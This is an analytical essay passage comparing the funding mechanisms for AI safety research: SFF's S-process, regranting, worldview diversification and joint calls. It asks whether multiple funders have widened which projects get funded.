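A single funder can also refuse to fund dangerous work, such as publishing a method that makes AI systems easier to misuse. With several funders, one mistaken approval is enough for the work to be funded. The funders could share a veto over such work, but SFF's experience suggests that this needs clear rules. The company that runs SFF's process said that its nine outside advisers could not approve or veto grants, and that its earlier messages had wrongly implied they could.

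### The case for several

The strongest argument for other funders is that they might see promise in a project that Coefficient, which has most of the field's money, has turned down.

Funders also have different interests. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose products it might have to criticize. Coefficient invests in some AI and biosecurity companies, and by default gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it won't profit from the policies it supports. Astralis takes no money from large AI companies or their employees. If a field has only one funder, that funder's conflicts of interest can affect all of the field's work.

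Funders can also disappear. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024 and 20 in 2025, then closed in August 2026. The Navigation Fund announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money doesn't seem to have materialized. The AI Safety Fund created by a group of AI companies is winding down. The field survived these losses because it had other funders, but losing Coefficient would have been far more serious.

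The existing alternatives are small and not very independent, which weakens this case. They share donors and evaluators, and some back the same groups. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters of the research organization's 2025 funding, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF. This may simply mean that FAR.AI does good work. But if all five were choosing the same kinds of project, having five funders would add little variety to the field.

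### How the S-process works

SFF has tried to get several independent opinions out of a single fund. Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed its method, the S-process (S for "simulation"), together, according to the fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

Each recommender estimates the value of giving an application its first dollar and how quickly further dollars lose value. The funder makes similar estimates about the recommenders to indicate how much money it wants each to direct. An algorithm then hands out the money in small steps. At each step, a recommender's money goes to the application that recommender now values most, and the algorithm updates the estimates. The recommenders discuss the result and revise their numbers, and the funder has the final say.

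Suppose recommenders A and B each divide $60,000 among three projects. A values the first dollar for project X at 10 and for project Y at 6, and sees no value in Z. B values the first dollar for Z at 10 and for Y at 6, and sees no value in X. The value of another dollar falls steadily as a project receives more money, reaching zero at $100,000. A funds X until another dollar would be worth as much in Y, then splits the rest between them. B does the same with Z and Y. X and Z end up with about $51,000 each and Y with about $18,000. If A and B had averaged their values first, Y would have received about $47,000 and X and Z about $36,000 each.

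The S-process therefore favors a project that one recommender loves over one that all of them quite like. This is deliberate, as Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) says that the design generally favors projects "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". Recommenders can publicly disown a grant without stopping it, as two did in 2025 for the company Ovelle Bio, which still received a recommendation of $667,000.

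Since 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has also included a simulated recommender that uses the average of the recommenders' values. In the 2024 round, three grants had support only from this average, so no individual recommender had ranked them high enough to fund them (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024).

The 2025 round added a feature with the opposite effect. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), applicants could take part of their money as a pledge to match outside donations, in return for a better evaluation. About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended took this form. SFF hoped to bring in other donors and make its grantees less dependent on it. But a project can collect the matching money only if it also persuades an outside donor, so this part of the budget requires two approvals,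 as in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy. An unusual project that appeals to only one funder could miss out on this money.

The process depends on the people who run it. In 2026 the chief executive of the company behind it admitted that the year's round had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators". The company also declined to handle some applications that the recommenders had endorsed. Even recommenders who judge independently don't allocate money independently if somebody else can stop the payment.

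### Regranting, worldviews and joint calls

**Regranting** gives individuals a budget and lets them choose grants alone. Manifund's regrantors do this in public, and donors can choose which regrantor to support. SFF has a version called Speculation Grants, in which about 40 people each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to grant quickly. Winning one of these grants guarantees an application a place in the next S-process round, so it needs the support of only one of the 40 to get that far. Lightcone Commons lets some evaluators fund a project immediately, then reimburses them from the first money the project receives in the next round.

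These arrangements are polyarchies with small budgets. Manifund's 144 grants in 2025 averaged about $42,000, compared with roughly $1.8 million for Coefficient's 232. The arrangements help people whom a large funder might never notice, but as in any polyarchy, one mistaken approval is enough to fund a bad project.

Worldview diversification is Open Philanthropy's name for dividing one donor's budget among the recommendations of several incompatible outlooks, such as one that gives great weight to future generations, one that focuses on people alive today and one that also gives great weight to animals. The donor gives each outlook a large share, even if one has a higher estimated return. The method is useful when nobody can compare the returns with confidence.

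The practice still seems to shape how Coefficient spends. On July 23, 2026, it announced $1 billion for GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, mainly in global health. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) notes that Coefficient had previously committed $175 million for the year. At the time, it was also on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety.

Funding many causes doesn't guarantee variety within AI safety. Coefficient has one AI team that plans for powerful AI arriving within a few years, while its other AI teams, organized by theme, hedge across different arrival dates. This protects its portfolio against a mistaken forecast, but the same organization still decides which research is sound.

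**Joint calls** let several funders pay for one competition. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org invited proposals on the safety of systems with many AI agents. They offered up to $10 million in total, with awards either up to $300,000 or between $300,000 and $1 million. The Alignment Project is another pooled fund.

A joint call means fewer applications and avoids duplicate grants, but it leaves applicants with one panel instead of five unless each funder can also pick projects on its own. A joint call makes most sense for a subject that no single funder would support at a useful scale. The multi-agent call closed in August 2026 and had announced no winners by November, so it's too early to say what it added.

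### Have they widened what gets funded?

The best natural comparison comes from the second half of 2023, when SFF and Lightspeed Grants ran at the same time with different recommenders. Their applicants were similar, and Tallinn was the largest funder of both. In the published results, about 95 recipients got money through Lightspeed, 33 through the SFF round, and only ten through both. The two sets of judges seem to have reached many more people than either would have alone.

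However, SFF deliberately decided second to avoid overfunding anyone Lightspeed had already supported. Some projects may have received nothing from SFF because they no longer needed the money. The small overlap therefore makes the judges' disagreement look larger than it was, though avoiding duplicate grants was useful in itself.

In 2024 SFF added a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track, each with three recommenders of its own, to its Main Track. That year, 34 of its 80 listed grants, accounting for 24% of the money, received nothing from the Main Track. In 2025 this was true of 28 of 88 grants, accounting for 13% of the money. The extra tracks apparently helped many small projects that the six Main Track recommenders would have missed.

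But this is also an upper estimate. Once the Freedom Track's money has filled a project's budget, the algorithm sends the main recommenders' money elsewhere, even if they like the project. SFF also says that recommenders judged many applications outside their own tracks in 2025.

The tracks did change some large decisions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations in the field, received a recommendation of $54,000 in 2024. In 2025 it received $1.6 million, mostly as a matching pledge. The Freedom Track accounted for 97% of that, and the Main Track offered $46,000. The gap between the tracks could come from different values, different forecasts or the order in which the algorithm paid out, and the published figures don't show which.

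SFF's money did not stay evenly divided after it added tracks. The Freedom Track's share of SFF's recommendations rose from 17% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 49% in the 2026 main round. In that 2026 round, the track had expected to direct $2–4 million and directed $31 million. Under the S-process, the funder decides how much to trust each recommender, so a system designed to collect many opinions can still let a few recommenders direct half the money.

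The range of causes hasn't widened either. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that 86% of SFF's money went to AI in 2025 and about 7% to biosecurity. It also suggests, from a less careful look at earlier years, that SFF used to spread its money more broadly, for instance on reducing the risk of nuclear war. The concentration on AI may be a sensible response to rapid progress in the field, and these figures don't show whether the AI money went to a wider range of approaches.

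To find that out, someone would have to classify grants by approach and by the assumptions they depend on, instead of by cause. The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund offers a chance to do this. Lightcone Commons took over its pending applications, BlueDot now makes many small grants, and a successor called the Transformative AI Fund accepts new proposals. Comparing the kinds of work the old fund supported with the kinds its former applicants can now get money for would show whether replacing one small funder with three made any difference.
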